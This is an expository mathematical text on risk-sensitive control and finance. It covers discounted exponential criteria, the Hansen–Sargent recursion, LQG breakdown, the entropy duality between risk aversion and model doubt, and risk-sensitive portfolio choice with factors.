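Many problems have no final date, so decision-makers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by β^k for some β below 1. With a risk-neutral objective, discounting makes every step look the same, and some stationary policy is optimal. With a nonzero exponent, this is no longer guaranteed, because

J_p(βG) = (1/p) log E[exp(pβG)] = βJ_(βp)(G)

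A decision-maker who scales a future total G by β therefore evaluates it with exponent βp. After k steps the effective exponent is β^k p, which tends to zero. The decision-maker is most cautious about the first rewards and almost risk-neutral about distant ones. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, express this in a recursion with the exponent as a second variable:

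W(i, p) = max over a of { r(i, a) + (1/p) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(pβW(j, βp)) }

In *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976), Jaquette showed that optimal policies exist for this problem but need not be stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reproduce one of his examples, with β = ½ and p = −1. Every second step, the decision-maker chooses between two options. The bold option yields a reward of 8 on the next step with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. The cautious option yields 1 immediately and 8 on the next step with probability 0.1. With the next step's reward discounted by half, the mean is 2 for the bold option and 1.4 for the cautious one.

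| Choice | Effective exponent | Score of bold option | Score of cautious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1 | 0.675 | 1.103 |
| second | −1/4 | 1.520 | 1.261 |
| distant future | near 0 | near 2 | near 1.4 |

The scores are in units of reward at the time of the choice. The two options are equally good at an exponent of about −0.456, so the optimal policy is to choose the cautious option once and the bold one at every step after that.

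This plan is time-consistent only if the decision-maker knows how much time has passed, though they don't need to track past rewards. If they still use an exponent of −1/4 at the second choice, they will follow the plan. If they treat that choice as the first and use −1 again, they will choose the cautious option instead.

### The recursion of Hansen and Sargent

Another way to discount keeps the exponent fixed. The decision-maker calculates a certainty equivalent one step ahead with the full exponent and discounts afterwards:

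V(i) = max over a of { r(i, a) + (β/p) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(pV(j)) }

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace this approach, for linear systems with quadratic costs, to Hansen and Sargent (1995). Only the position of β changes, but the same function V now appears on both sides of the recursion, so the same rule is optimal at every step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that the recursion has a unique bounded solution and an optimal stationary policy when rewards are bounded and the model meets standard continuity conditions. In Jaquette's example, the decision-maker always chooses the cautious option, and the optimal score is about 1.40.

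The two recursions agree when β = 1. When β is below 1, the Hansen–Sargent score depends on when the decision-maker learns the outcome, so it is not the certainty equivalent of a single discounted total. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the reward two steps from now is +1 or −1, again with β = ½ and p = −1. The Hansen–Sargent score is −0.060 if the toss takes place after one step and −0.108 if it takes place after two. Learning the outcome earlier raises the score even though the decision-maker has no choices to make. The discounted-total objective gives −0.031 in both cases.

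A decision-maker who cares only about the distribution of the discounted total should accept a policy that changes over time. One who wants the same attitude to risk at every date can use the Hansen–Sargent recursion, but will then also care about when news arrives. Economists often choose the recursion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a result of Bommier and Le Grand (2019) that greater risk aversion under this recursion always leads households to save more as a precaution, which is not true of some other recursive preferences.

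### How long the early caution lasts

When there are finitely many states and actions, Bäuerle and colleagues prove that for every discount factor there is an interval of exponents around zero on which a single stationary policy is optimal. In the discounted-total problem, the exponent β^k p tends to zero, so it eventually enters this interval, and from then on the decision-maker can use the same rule. Jaquette had already stated this result, but Bäuerle and colleagues found that an inequality in his argument was false and supplied a new proof. The result can fail when there are infinitely many states.

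Their numerical example is a repeated lottery with a prize of 7, a discount factor of 0.95 and an exponent of −1. Before each draw, the player can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, play for free with a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and play with a 20 per cent chance. Each draw takes two steps. The optimal policy is to accept the payment for the first four draws and pay for the 80 per cent chance in all later ones. It scores 22.8, against 21.4 for the best stationary policy.

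As the discount factor approaches 1, the effective exponent shrinks more slowly and the early phase grows longer. At β = 0.99, the player accepts the payment on each of the first 20 draws. In the limit without discounting, accepting it every time gives the best long-run average score at p = −1. The best undiscounted rule therefore matches the player's rule for the first draws rather than the one the player eventually settles on.

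In the risk-neutral case, a theorem named after David Blackwell guarantees a stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. For nonzero exponents, Bäuerle and colleagues report that if the chain mixes well under every policy and β is close enough to 1, the first rule of the discounted policy is optimal for the long-run average. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the classical proof does not carry over because it compares finitely many stationary policies, while the candidates here include infinitely many policies that change with time.

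The optimal policy for the long-run average also changes with the exponent. In the lottery, paying for better odds is best for exponents between about −0.67 and 0.43, and accepting the payment is best below that range. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) shows more generally that the exponents split into intervals, with one optimal policy on each. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the policy only near a boundary between intervals.

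### Exponents just below zero

For discounted rewards, Bäuerle and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is optimal for all exponents from some negative value up to zero if and only if it is "moment optimal". Such a policy has the highest mean discounted reward, the lowest variance among policies that tie on the mean, the highest third moment among those that still tie, then the lowest fourth, and so on. A decision-maker who cares only about the mean can therefore use a slightly negative exponent to break ties without lowering the expected reward.

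How close to zero the exponent must be depends on how close the policies are to a tie. In another of their examples, the decision-maker chooses once between two lotteries with variances of 1 and 0.36. Payments attached to the more volatile lottery raise its mean above the other's by (β − ½)². At β = 0.51 the difference is only 0.0001, and the decision-maker switches to the less volatile lottery once the exponent falls below about −0.0012. At β = ½ the means are equal, and the less volatile lottery is optimal for every exponent from zero down to about −3.49. Below that, its small chance of a larger loss outweighs its lower variance.

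## Why does a negative exponent protect against a wrong model, and when does it break down?

Engineers first solved the risk-sensitive problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found an explicit formula for the optimal control and related it to a game. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that the optimal control stays linear when the controller has to estimate the state. A risk-averse controller in these systems acts as if the noise were working against it. If the exponent is too far below zero, every control has an infinitely bad score.

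### One step of a linear system

Control theorists minimise costs, so this example uses the cost convention, with theta = −p. Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and should be zero. The controller applies a push u, and then normal noise w with mean zero and variance v moves the quantity to x₁ = x₀ + u + w. The cost is

C = (ru² + x₁²)/2

where r is the price of pushing. Write m for x₀ + u, the expected final position. As long as theta × v is below 1, the expectation of exp(theta C) is a standard normal integral, and the score is

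(1/theta) log E[exp(theta C)] = ru²/2 + m²/(2(1 − theta v)) − log(1 − theta v)/(2 theta)

The last term does not depend on the push. Setting the derivative of the others to zero gives

u = −x₀ / (1 + r(1 − theta v))

At theta = 0 the variance drops out, so the best push is the same as if there were no noise. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, which is different from the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Jacobson pointed out that this property fails for an exponential criterion, because the control then depends on the size of the noise.

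For small theta, expanding the score gives

(ru² + m² + v)/2 + (theta/2)(m²v + v²/2)

The first term is the mean cost, and the bracket multiplying theta/2 is the variance of the cost, as in the general expansion. Pushing harder reduces m, which reduces the part of the variance that the controller can influence.

The table takes x₀ = 2, r = 1 and v = 1.

| theta | Push u | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Score |
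|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.67 | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.33 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | −1.82 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 3.10 |
| towards 1 | −2.00 | 2.50 | 0.71 | infinite |

As theta approaches 1, the push approaches a finite limit, but the score diverges. For large x₁, exp(theta C) grows like exp(theta x₁²/2), while the normal density shrinks like exp(−x₁²/(2v)). At theta v = 1 the growth cancels the decay, and the expectation is infinite whatever the controller does. This breakdown, which Stanford's slides call "neurotic breakdown", occurs at exponent p = −1/v.

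Breakdown requires a cost that grows at least as fast as the square of normal noise. It cannot happen at any exponent if the cost is bounded. Nor can it happen to a risk-averse investor whose log wealth follows Brownian motion with constant coefficients, because log wealth is only linear in the noise. (Expected power utility can be infinite in other portfolio models.)

### Several steps and a falling threshold

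With more steps, let the state follow x_(t+1) = ax_t + bu_t + w_t, with a cost of (qx_t² + ru_t²)/2 at each step and a quadratic cost at the end. The best score from state x at time t is then P_t x²/2 plus a constant. Working backwards from the end, each step first inflates P to allow for the noise and then applies the usual formula:

P̃ = P_(t+1) / (1 − theta v P_(t+1))

P_t = q + a²rP̃ / (r + b²P̃)

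u_t = −abP̃x_t / (r + b²P̃)

This is a Riccati recursion, the standard tool for linear systems with quadratic costs, with P̃ in place of P_(t+1). Stanford's slides give the matrix version. The controller breaks down if theta v P_(t+1) reaches 1 at any step, so a controller that is safe over a short horizon can break down over a longer one.

Suppose a = b = v = 1, the price of pushing is r = 4, and the only cost of being off target is x²/2 at the end. The recursion simplifies to

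1/P_t = 1/P_(t+1) + 1/4 − theta

and with n steps the critical value of theta is (1 + (n − 1)/4)/n. It falls from 1 for a single step to 0.625 for two and 0.325 for ten, and approaches 0.25 as n grows. Van den Broek and colleagues find the same pattern in continuous time. Their threshold is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to the length of the horizon and a term that depends only on the noise and the price of control.

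A controller with theta = 0.3 therefore has a finite score over 14 steps but not over 15. Near that limit, it also behaves very differently from a risk-neutral controller. With 14 steps to go, the risk-neutral controller immediately removes about 6 per cent of the deviation, whereas the controller with theta = 0.3 removes 83 per cent, even though the score penalizes pushing heavily. With only one step left, the controller with theta = 0.3 would remove 26 per cent.

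Stanford's slides compare controllers that differ only in theta, using an example with several linked states. Raising theta from 0 to 1.25 increases the mean cost by 4.5 per cent and reduces the standard deviation by 8.4 per cent. Raising it again to 2 increases the mean by a further 15 per cent but reduces the standard deviation by only another 2 per cent. As in the investment problem, the first steps away from risk neutrality reduce variability with the least loss of average performance.

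### Optimists and pessimists

Whittle showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds. The controller can still replace the noise with a single number and solve a problem without randomness, but the number is no longer zero. In *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986), Whittle returned to the question of what "certainty equivalence" should mean given this change.

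Vitale explains the method Whittle set out in 1990. It subtracts from the cost a penalty for unlikely noise, and Whittle called the result the stress. In the one-step example the stress is

(ru² + (x₀ + u + w)²)/2 − w²/(2 theta v)

A risk-averse controller finds the noise w that maximises this expression and the push u that minimises it. For a given push, the worst noise is

w = theta v m / (1 − theta v)

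which has the same sign as m and so drives the quantity further from its target. Substituting it into the stress gives ru²/2 + m²/(2(1 − theta v)), exactly the part of the score that depends on the push. At theta = 0.5 in the first table, the controller prepares for noise of 0.67. The push of −1.33 is what a risk-neutral controller would apply if that noise were certain.

For a risk-seeking controller theta is negative, so the penalty changes sign and the controller minimises the stress over the noise as well. At theta = −1 the controller pushes by only −0.67 and relies on the imagined noise to contribute another −0.67.

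Pessimism makes the controller act more aggressively here, and Vitale finds similar behavior in economic models. A risk-averse central bank changes interest rates more aggressively than a risk-neutral one, which makes inflation less volatile. A risk-averse monopolist facing uncertain demand produces more, accepting lower average profits to make them less variable.

When costs are bounded, unlimited pessimism can instead lead the controller to do nothing. Van den Broek and colleagues study systems in which the noise is strongest where control has the lowest cost. Their controller does nothing as theta goes to infinity, because the worst noise would defeat any effort. The same happens in the optimistic limit, as theta goes to minus infinity, because the best noise makes effort unnecessary. With quadratic costs, breakdown occurs before pessimism can make the controller do nothing.

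### The entropy formula

The penalty on unlikely noise is a special case of a formula that holds for any reward. Return to rewards and let p be negative. Let P be the decision-maker's model of the reward F, and let Q be any alternative distribution. Then

J_p(F) = minimum over Q of { E_Q[F] + (1/|p|) D(Q‖P) }

where D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy of Q from P. It is as if an opponent could replace the model with a worse one, but had to pay the decision-maker 1/|p| for each unit of relative entropy.

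The proof uses P_p, the reweighted distribution from the derivation of the variance penalty, which multiplies each probability by exp(pF) and rescales. The logarithm of the ratio of P_p to P is pF − K(p), where K(p) = log E[exp(pF)]. Splitting the ratio of Q to P into the ratio of Q to P_p and the ratio of P_p to P gives

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_p) + pE_Q[F] − K(p)

Dividing by |p| and adding E_Q[F] cancels the terms in E_Q[F], since p/|p| = −1. What remains is

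E_Q[F] + (1/|p|) D(Q‖P) = J_p(F) + (1/|p|) D(Q‖P_p)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_p. So the minimum is J_p(F), and the worst distribution is the reweighted one, P_p.

For positive p, the minimum becomes a maximum and the entropy term changes sign, so the decision-maker imagines an opponent who helps. *A Variational Formula for Risk-Sensitive Reward* (Anantharam and Borkar, 2015) derives a related formula for the eigenvalue that gives the long-run score. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* give the formula for costs with a minimum and a plus sign, but for positive theta it should have a maximum and a minus sign. Otherwise, the noise would help a risk-averse controller.

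When F is normal with variance σ², the opponent's reweighting lowers its mean by |p|σ² and has a relative entropy of p²σ²/2. Weighted by 1/|p|, the entropy term is |p|σ²/2, which offsets half of the drop in the mean and leaves the familiar deduction of |p|σ²/2.

The 60/40 bet with a stake of one tenth works almost the same way. At p = −1, the reweighted chance of winning is 0.551, which gives expected log growth of only 0.00521. Adding the entropy term of 0.00494 brings the score back to 0.01015.

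### Jacobson's game and H-infinity control

Shifting the mean of normal noise with variance v by w produces a relative entropy of w²/(2v). Dividing this by theta gives the penalty in Whittle's stress, so the entropy formula explains why the controller's problem is equivalent to a game against a disturbance. In the one-step example, the opponent also increases the variance of the noise from v to v/(1 − theta v). That changes the score but not the best push, so a game without randomness is enough to find the control.

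Jacobson related one of his two exponential criteria to a noncooperative game, in which the disturbance opposes the controller, as a pessimist would expect, and the other to a cooperative game, in which the disturbance helps. Moore credits Jacobson with showing that engineers can use the risk-sensitive approach to adjust how robust a controller is.

The equivalence is exact because the system is linear and the noise is normal. For nonlinear systems, James (1994) reports that the risk-sensitive problem becomes a game in the limit of small noise and the risk-neutral problem in the limit of small risk aversion. The one-step formula illustrates the first limit. If v shrinks while theta grows to keep theta v fixed, the logarithmic term in the score disappears and only the value of the game remains.

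In the game, a disturbance of size w adds about w²/2 to the cost for large w, and the opponent incurs a penalty of w²/(2 theta v) for it. Breakdown occurs once theta v exceeds 1, because the added cost then grows faster than the penalty and the opponent can raise the stress without limit by choosing larger disturbances.

Glover and Doyle connected this problem to H-infinity control in 1988. H-infinity control assigns no probabilities to disturbances. It looks for a controller that limits how much cost a disturbance can cause in proportion to its energy, the sum of its squares. The game provides such a limit, because its value is the most that the opponent can achieve. In the one-step example, every disturbance w satisfies

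C ≤ rx₀² / (2(1 + r(1 − theta v))) + w²/(2 theta v)

With the numbers in the first table and theta = 0.9, the cost never exceeds 1.82 + 0.56w². The risk-neutral controller would need a constant of 5.5 to meet a bound with the same coefficient on w². The coefficient falls toward ½ as theta rises to its breakdown value. No controller can guarantee a coefficient below ½, because it must act before the disturbance arrives.

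This differs from ordinary worst-case planning, which requires the disturbance to be bounded. Wang and Chapman note that worst-case planning has been very successful in aerospace, but that assuming bounded disturbances may not suit every application. Normally distributed noise has no bound, so the entropy approach penalizes the opponent for large disturbances instead of ruling them out.

### Doubt about the model

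*"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) uses the same mathematics to describe a decision-maker who distrusts a model. The decision-maker regards the model as a good approximation but doesn't assign probabilities to the alternatives, and so looks for a decision rule that works reasonably well across all models close to it. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) applies the idea to whole economies in which both private agents and policymakers recognise that their models are approximations.

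In the first stage of the method, the decision-maker solves the problem as if the future were known, exactly as someone who fully trusted the model would. All the caution comes from the second stage, where they forecast the future with a distorted model derived from a game against an opponent who minimises their reward.

Hansen and Sargent's theta is the penalty on the opponent per unit of squared disturbance. It equals 1/(2|p|) and is different from the theta in the cost convention. A large value means little doubt about the model, and an infinite value means complete confidence in it.

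The earlier investment example shows what the distorted forecast looks like. The risky asset has an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility s of 20 per cent, and the investor with p = −1 puts 62.5 per cent of wealth in it. Suppose the opponent changes the excess return by d. Expected log growth changes by xd, where x is the share in the asset, and the relative entropy is d²/(2s²) a year. At a price of 1/|p|, the opponent does best with

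d = −|p|xs²

or −2.5 percentage points. The investor with p = −1 therefore holds the same portfolio as a Kelly investor who expects an excess return of 2.5 per cent, because 0.025/0.04 is 62.5 per cent. More generally, a fractional Kelly investor who holds a fraction c of the Kelly position acts like a Kelly investor who multiplies the estimated excess return by c.

A decision-maker might find it more natural to limit how wrong the model can be than to choose a price. Suppose they consider every Q whose relative entropy is at most η. The entropy formula then gives a lower bound on average reward of J_p − η/|p| for each negative p, and the best bound comes from choosing the exponent that makes this largest. For a normal reward that exponent is −√(2η)/σ, and the bound is

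μ − σ√(2η)

A fixed amount of doubt therefore penalizes the standard deviation, not the variance. For controllers who limit doubt in this way, the constant part of the score matters, even though it doesn't affect the control for a given theta. Petersen derives an explicit formula for the whole optimal cost in discrete time and applies it to problems of this kind.

Keeping the exponent fixed and keeping the limit on relative entropy fixed lead to different choices when the excess return changes. At p = −1 and an excess return of 5 per cent, the worst model has a relative entropy of 0.0078 a year. If the excess return doubles to 10 per cent, an investor who keeps p = −1 doubles the risky share to 125 per cent. The worst model's entropy then quadruples, so a constant exponent does not represent a constant amount of doubt. An investor who instead keeps the entropy limit at 0.0078 raises the share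 to 187.5 per cent, and now behaves as if p were −1/3.

### What the formula guarantees

Rearranging the entropy formula gives a guarantee that holds for any policy and any negative p:

E_Q[F] ≥ J_p(F) − (1/|p|) D(Q‖P)

If the model is wrong and the true distribution is Q, average reward can fall short of the score by at most the relative entropy divided by |p|. A more negative exponent lowers the score but also reduces the loss per unit of error. Hansen and Sargent describe robustness in similar terms, as a limit on how fast the objective can deteriorate as the model gets worse.

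In the 60/40 bet, suppose the true chance of winning is 0.5. The relative entropy is then 0.0204, so at p = −1 the formula guarantees expected log growth of at least −0.0103. The actual expected log growth is −0.0050. If the true chance is 0.55, which is close to the worst case for this exponent, the guaranteed minimum and the actual value are both about 0.0050.

The next table shows how the two earlier investors fare when the true excess return differs from the 5 per cent they expect. The figures are expected log growth above the safe rate, in percentage points a year.

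| True excess return | Kelly investor, 125% share | Investor with p = −1, 62.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.25 | 3.91 |
| 5% | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0% | −3.13 | −0.78 |

The more cautious investor does better if the true excess return is below 3.75 per cent and worse if it is above. If the model is right, this investor gives up 0.78 percentage points a year.

The guarantee is useful only when the truth is close to P in relative entropy. If an event can happen that P gives zero probability, the relative entropy is infinite and no exponent gives a guarantee. For example, the person taking the other side of the 60/40 bet might refuse to pay after losing. The gambler's model has only two outcomes, so no negative exponent accounts for this third one.

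In continuous time, the formula covers errors in expected returns but not errors in volatility or jumps that the model leaves out. An investor who could watch a Brownian price continuously could work out its volatility exactly from any interval, however short, so a model with a different volatility has infinite relative entropy. A model in which prices jump does too.

A smaller position may help anyway. If volatility is really 40 per cent instead of 20, the Kelly investor's expected growth is 6.25 points a year below the safe rate, while the investor with p = −1 just matches it. The second investor does better because they hold less of the asset, but the entropy formula does not bound the loss.

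Even when the model error has finite relative entropy and the guarantee holds, the cautious policy can do worse than the risk-neutral one. Suppose the push in the first table's example is twice as effective as the model assumes. The risk-neutral controller happens to land on target, with a mean cost of 1.00. At theta = 0.5 the controller overshoots and the mean cost is 1.61. At theta = 0.9 it is 3.49, which is still within the guaranteed limit of 4.93. The cautious controller is designed to counter noise that would move the quantity away from the target, and its strong response is harmful when the error is in the other direction.

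### A taste for risk or doubt about the model?

Hansen and Sargent point out that a risk-sensitive problem and the corresponding robust one lead to the same decision rule. The entropy formula is an identity, so for a fixed model P, someone who trusts P but dislikes risk ranks every policy the same way as someone who is neutral towards F but doubts P. We therefore cannot tell from choices made under that one model whether p reflects dislike of risk or doubt about P.

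Evidence from outside that setting can help distinguish a taste for risk from doubt. For example, a person could choose between gambles with known odds, such as bets on a fair coin. The exponent should be the same for the coin as for stocks if it reflects a taste for risk, but much closer to zero for the coin if it reflects doubt. Doubt should also shrink as someone gathers more data about a market, whereas there is no particular reason for a taste to change. These tests require assumptions about how tastes and doubts carry over from one setting to another, but the assumptions are reasonable.

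Another reply is to ask how much doubt is sensible. Kasa limits relative entropy so that people guard only against models that could plausibly have produced the data they have seen. According to QuantEcon, Barillas and colleagues reinterpreted robustness in 2009 through detection-error probabilities. A detection-error probability is the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of two models assumed to be equally likely beforehand. A value near one half means the models are hard to tell apart using the data.

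For the investor with p = −1, the two models have excess returns of 5 and 2.5 per cent. The test picks the wrong model 39 per cent of the time with 20 years of data and 27 per cent of the time with a century of data. At p = −4, the worst model has an excess return of 1 per cent, and the error rates are 33 and 16 per cent. This much doubt is reasonable for a stock investor, so we need not assume an unusual dislike of risk. This makes the second interpretation plausible but doesn't prove it, since an investor could also strongly dislike risk.

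Hansen and Sargent also consider asset prices, but to address a different ambiguity. In their example, a household saves out of an uncertain income, with parameters based on postwar US data and a discount factor of 0.9971. If the household doubts the income model, it saves more as a precaution. A household without doubts but with a discount factor of 0.9995 would consume and save exactly the same amounts as the doubting one, so data on saving cannot separate doubt from patience.

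The two households would, however, value risky future payments differently, so we can tell them apart by asset prices. But we can't tell from prices whether a household's valuations reflect doubt about its model or its attitude to risk, because it would use the same reweighted probabilities in either case.

### The investor's game

*Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) applies the entropy formula to a fund manager whose clients compare the fund with a benchmark, such as a stock index. "Free energy" is a term from physics for log E[exp(ψ)]. Here ψ = pF, where F is the logarithm of the fund's value relative to the benchmark. The assets' expected returns depend on economic factors that the manager observes but cannot influence.

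In the standard form of control theory, decisions steer the state of a system. This problem does not fit that form because the manager's decisions affect only the reward, which includes random trading gains inside the exponential. In 2002, Kuroda and Nagai handled this by changing the probabilities in a way that depends on the portfolio, which turns the problem into a linear system with an exponential-quadratic criterion. Lleo and Runggaldier instead apply the entropy formula directly. The opponent chooses a drift γ for the Brownian noise and incurs a penalty of |γ|²/(2|p|) per unit of time, while the manager chooses the portfolio.

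The game has an explicit solution, which provably gives the same portfolio as Kuroda and Nagai's method. The opponent's change of probabilities is Kuroda and Nagai's change followed by a second one, which turns the exponential-quadratic problem into a game with an ordinary quadratic payoff.

The optimal portfolio puts a fraction c = 1/(1 − p) of the fund in the Kelly portfolio and 1 − c in a portfolio that tracks the benchmark, with an adjustment for changes in the factors. This optimal portfolio is also the Kelly portfolio for the opponent's distorted expected returns.

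Suppose the benchmark is fully invested in the single risky asset from the earlier example, with constant expected returns. At p = −1 the manager holds 112.5 per cent in the asset, which is half the Kelly share of 125 per cent plus half the benchmark share of 100 per cent. The opponent reduces the excess return only from 5 to 4.5 per cent, because the manager differs little from the benchmark. If the benchmark holds 150 per cent, the manager holds 137.5 per cent, and the opponent raises the excess return to 5.5 per cent. A manager who holds less of the asset than the benchmark falls behind when the asset does well, so a high return is the bad case. The exponent therefore protects against errors that would hurt performance relative to the benchmark, even when those errors would make the clients richer.

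Lleo and Runggaldier illustrate the method with p = −1 and 13 US exchange-traded funds. The benchmark is 90 per cent large companies and 10 per cent medium-sized ones. They estimate the model from daily returns between June 2018 and December 2024 and then simulate 5,000 five-year histories. Returns in the table are daily log returns above the money market rate.

| Portfolio | Mean | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
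|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.051% | 1.17% | 0.043 |
| Risk-sensitive, p = −1 | 0.244% | 4.32% | 0.057 |
| Kelly | 0.308% | 7.82% | 0.039 |

The risk-sensitive portfolio keeps 79 per cent of the Kelly portfolio's mean with 30 per cent of its variance, close to the 75 and 25 per cent in the simplest case. The absolute levels are much less believable than these ratios. The Kelly portfolio has an annual volatility of about 124 per cent and an average annual log return of 78 per cent above the money market rate, and even the risk-sensitive portfolio has an annual volatility of 69 per cent. These figures come from treating returns estimated over six and a half years as if they were known exactly.

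Lleo and Runggaldier present the exercise as an illustration, not a forecast. It also cannot test protection against a wrong model, because the simulated returns come from the manager's own model. Their companion paper (2026) moves the problem to discrete time and allows for unknown parameters. In that version, the manager explores by adding normal random perturbations to the portfolio, and the entropy formula produces a penalty on that exploration.

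## What changes when expected returns move over time?

So far, the expected excess return m has been the same at every date. Many forecasters believe that m rises and falls with interest rates, dividend yields and other indicators, which portfolio theorists call factors. An investor could put the latest forecast of m into the earlier formula for the best share, m/((1 − p)s²). For a nonzero exponent p, this is generally right only if surprises in the factors are unrelated to surprises in asset prices.

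By 1973, Merton had built factors into a continuous-time portfolio model. Bielecki and colleagues explain that the model was hard to use because finding the optimal policy meant solving a partial differential equation. This equation had few explicit solutions, and numerical methods could handle only about three factors. The long-run average of J_p turned out to be more tractable.

### How risk-sensitive control reached finance

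In *Game-theoretic approach to risk-sensitive benchmarked asset management*, Deshpande and Jacka (2015) credit Lefebvre and Montulet with the first financial application of risk-sensitive control, a study of how a firm should divide its assets between liquid and illiquid ones. They also credit Fleming (1995) with showing that some investment problems can be reformulated as risk-sensitive control problems. Fleming examined the limit of extreme risk aversion over a fixed horizon, and long-run growth with transaction costs.

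Bielecki and Pliska's 1999 article in *Applied Mathematics and Optimization* added factors that follow normally distributed processes, and made expected returns linear functions of them. The investor maximises the long-run J_p of log wealth per unit of time. The factors usually revert to a mean, as interest rates tend to do. The article also assumes that the random shocks to factors and to asset prices are uncorrelated.

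In *Optimal Long Term Growth Rate of Expected Utility of Wealth*, Fleming and Sheu (1999) solved a model in which the same shocks drive asset prices and expected returns. Kuroda and Nagai (2002) allowed correlation between the shocks to prices and to expected returns in the general linear model, and Davis and Lleo later added benchmarks and jumps.

### Removing wealth from the problem

Take one stock with volatility s and one factor Y, and measure log wealth F relative to the safe asset. The investor holds a share x in the stock, which may change with Y. Over a short time dt,

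dF = (xm(Y) − x²s²/2) dt + xs dW₁

dY = η(Y) dt + γ dW₂

where W₁ and W₂ are Brownian motions with correlation ρ, η is the factor's drift and γ its volatility. As in the benchmark problem, the random trading gains xs dW₁ keep this from being a standard control problem.

Kuroda and Nagai's method splits exp(pF) into two factors:

exp(pF) = M × exp(p ∫ f dt)

M = exp(∫ pxs dW₁ − ½ ∫ p²x²s² dt)

f = xm(Y) − (1 − p)x²s²/2

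For well-behaved policies, M has mean 1, so we can use it to reweight probabilities. Under the new probabilities, E[exp(pF)] becomes the expectation of exp(p ∫ f dt), which no longer contains the trading gains. This leaves a control problem with the factor as its state and f as its reward. *Risk-sensitive investment in a finite-factor model* (2014) points out that the best score then depends on the factor but not on the size of the portfolio.

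The reward f is the objective per unit of time from the problem with constant returns, evaluated at today's m. The reweighting also changes the factor's drift from η to

η + pργsx

so the portfolio now appears to steer the factor. It has no such power in reality. The extra drift records the fact that, for a risk-averse investor, the outcomes that matter most are those in which the stock does badly, and a correlated factor tends to move in a particular direction in those outcomes.

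Some later writers, including Deshpande and Jacka, credit this method to Kuroda and Nagai, but Fleming and Sheu had already used the same change of probabilities for a single stock in 1999.

### When today's forecast is enough

If ρ = 0, the extra drift vanishes and the investor cannot do better than maximise f at every moment. This gives the share

x = m(Y)/((1 − p)s²)

which is a fraction c = 1/(1 − p) of the Kelly share for today's factor level. Economists call such a policy myopic because it ignores how m may change later.

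With a negative exponent, the myopic policy minimises exp(p ∫ f dt) on every path of the factor, whatever the final date. Bielecki and Pliska use this to prove that the policy is optimal at every finite horizon and in the long run. The result also holds with several assets and with upper and lower limits on each holding. The investor then solves a small quadratic optimisation problem for the current factor levels, so a model with dozens of factors remains manageable.

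Finding the score takes more work than finding the policy. In the model with one factor, the best long-run score per unit of time, g, satisfies

g = η(y)v′ + ½γ²v″ + (p/2)γ²(v′)² + m(y)²/(2(1 − p)s²)

where v(y) measures how favorable the factor level y is, like the function v in the Markov chain. The third term is a variance penalty on changes in the investor's prospects. With uncorrelated shocks the investor bears this penalty but can do nothing about it, which is why it affects the score and not the share.

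### An interest-rate example

Bielecki and colleagues solve a case in which the only factor is the short-term interest rate. The rate follows the Vasicek model, drifting back towards its mean at a speed proportional to the gap. In their numerical example the mean is 5 per cent, the constant of proportionality is 1 per year and the rate's volatility is 2 percentage points. The stock has a volatility of 20 per cent and an expected return of 10 per cent when the rate is at its mean.

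In one case, the stock's expected return falls by one percentage point whenever the interest rate rises by one, so the expected excess return falls by two. An investor with p = −1 then holds 112.5 per cent of wealth in the stock when the rate is 3 per cent, 62.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent, and 12.5 per cent when it is 7 per cent.

For the Kelly investor, expected log growth is 9.125 per cent a year. The average interest rate contributes 5 points, the average excess return contributes 3.125, and movements in the excess return contribute the remaining 1 point. Growth at the best share is proportional to m², so a period of high returns adds more than an equally long period of low returns takes away. Bielecki and colleagues accordingly find that a more volatile interest rate improves the investor's opportunities.

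At other exponents, growth above the average interest rate is the Kelly figure multiplied by

4(θ + 1)/(θ + 2)²

With p = −θ/2, this equals (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)², or 1 − (1 − c)², the same fraction as when returns were constant. The result carries over because the investor holds the same fraction of the Kelly share at every interest rate.

| Exponent p | Average stock share | Growth | Score | Estimated variance | Asymptotic variance |
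|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125% | 9.13% | 9.13% | 0.0836 | 0.0836 |
| −1 | 62.5% | 8.09% | 7.06% | 0.0207 | 0.0210 |
| −3 | 31.3% | 6.80% | 6.02% | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |

The fifth column gives the paper's estimate, which is calculated from the gap between growth and score in the limit as p approaches 0. This estimate was badly wrong for the rare loss, but here it is within 2 per cent of the true figure. Log wealth is no longer normally distributed, because the investor's volatility changes with the interest rate, but with these parameters it is still close to normal.

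### The hedging term

When the shocks are correlated, today's forecast is no longer enough. Pham writes the general solution for several assets and factors. With the exponent written as p, the optimal portfolio is

π̂(y) = (1/(1 − p)) (σσᵀ)⁻¹ [ b(y) + σγᵀ∇φ(y) ]

Here b(y) is the list of expected excess returns, σ and γ are the matrices that translate shocks into movements of assets and factors, and ᵀ denotes the transpose. Over a long horizon T, log E[W^p] is roughly a constant times T plus φ(y), so the function φ describes how the starting factor level affects E[W^p].

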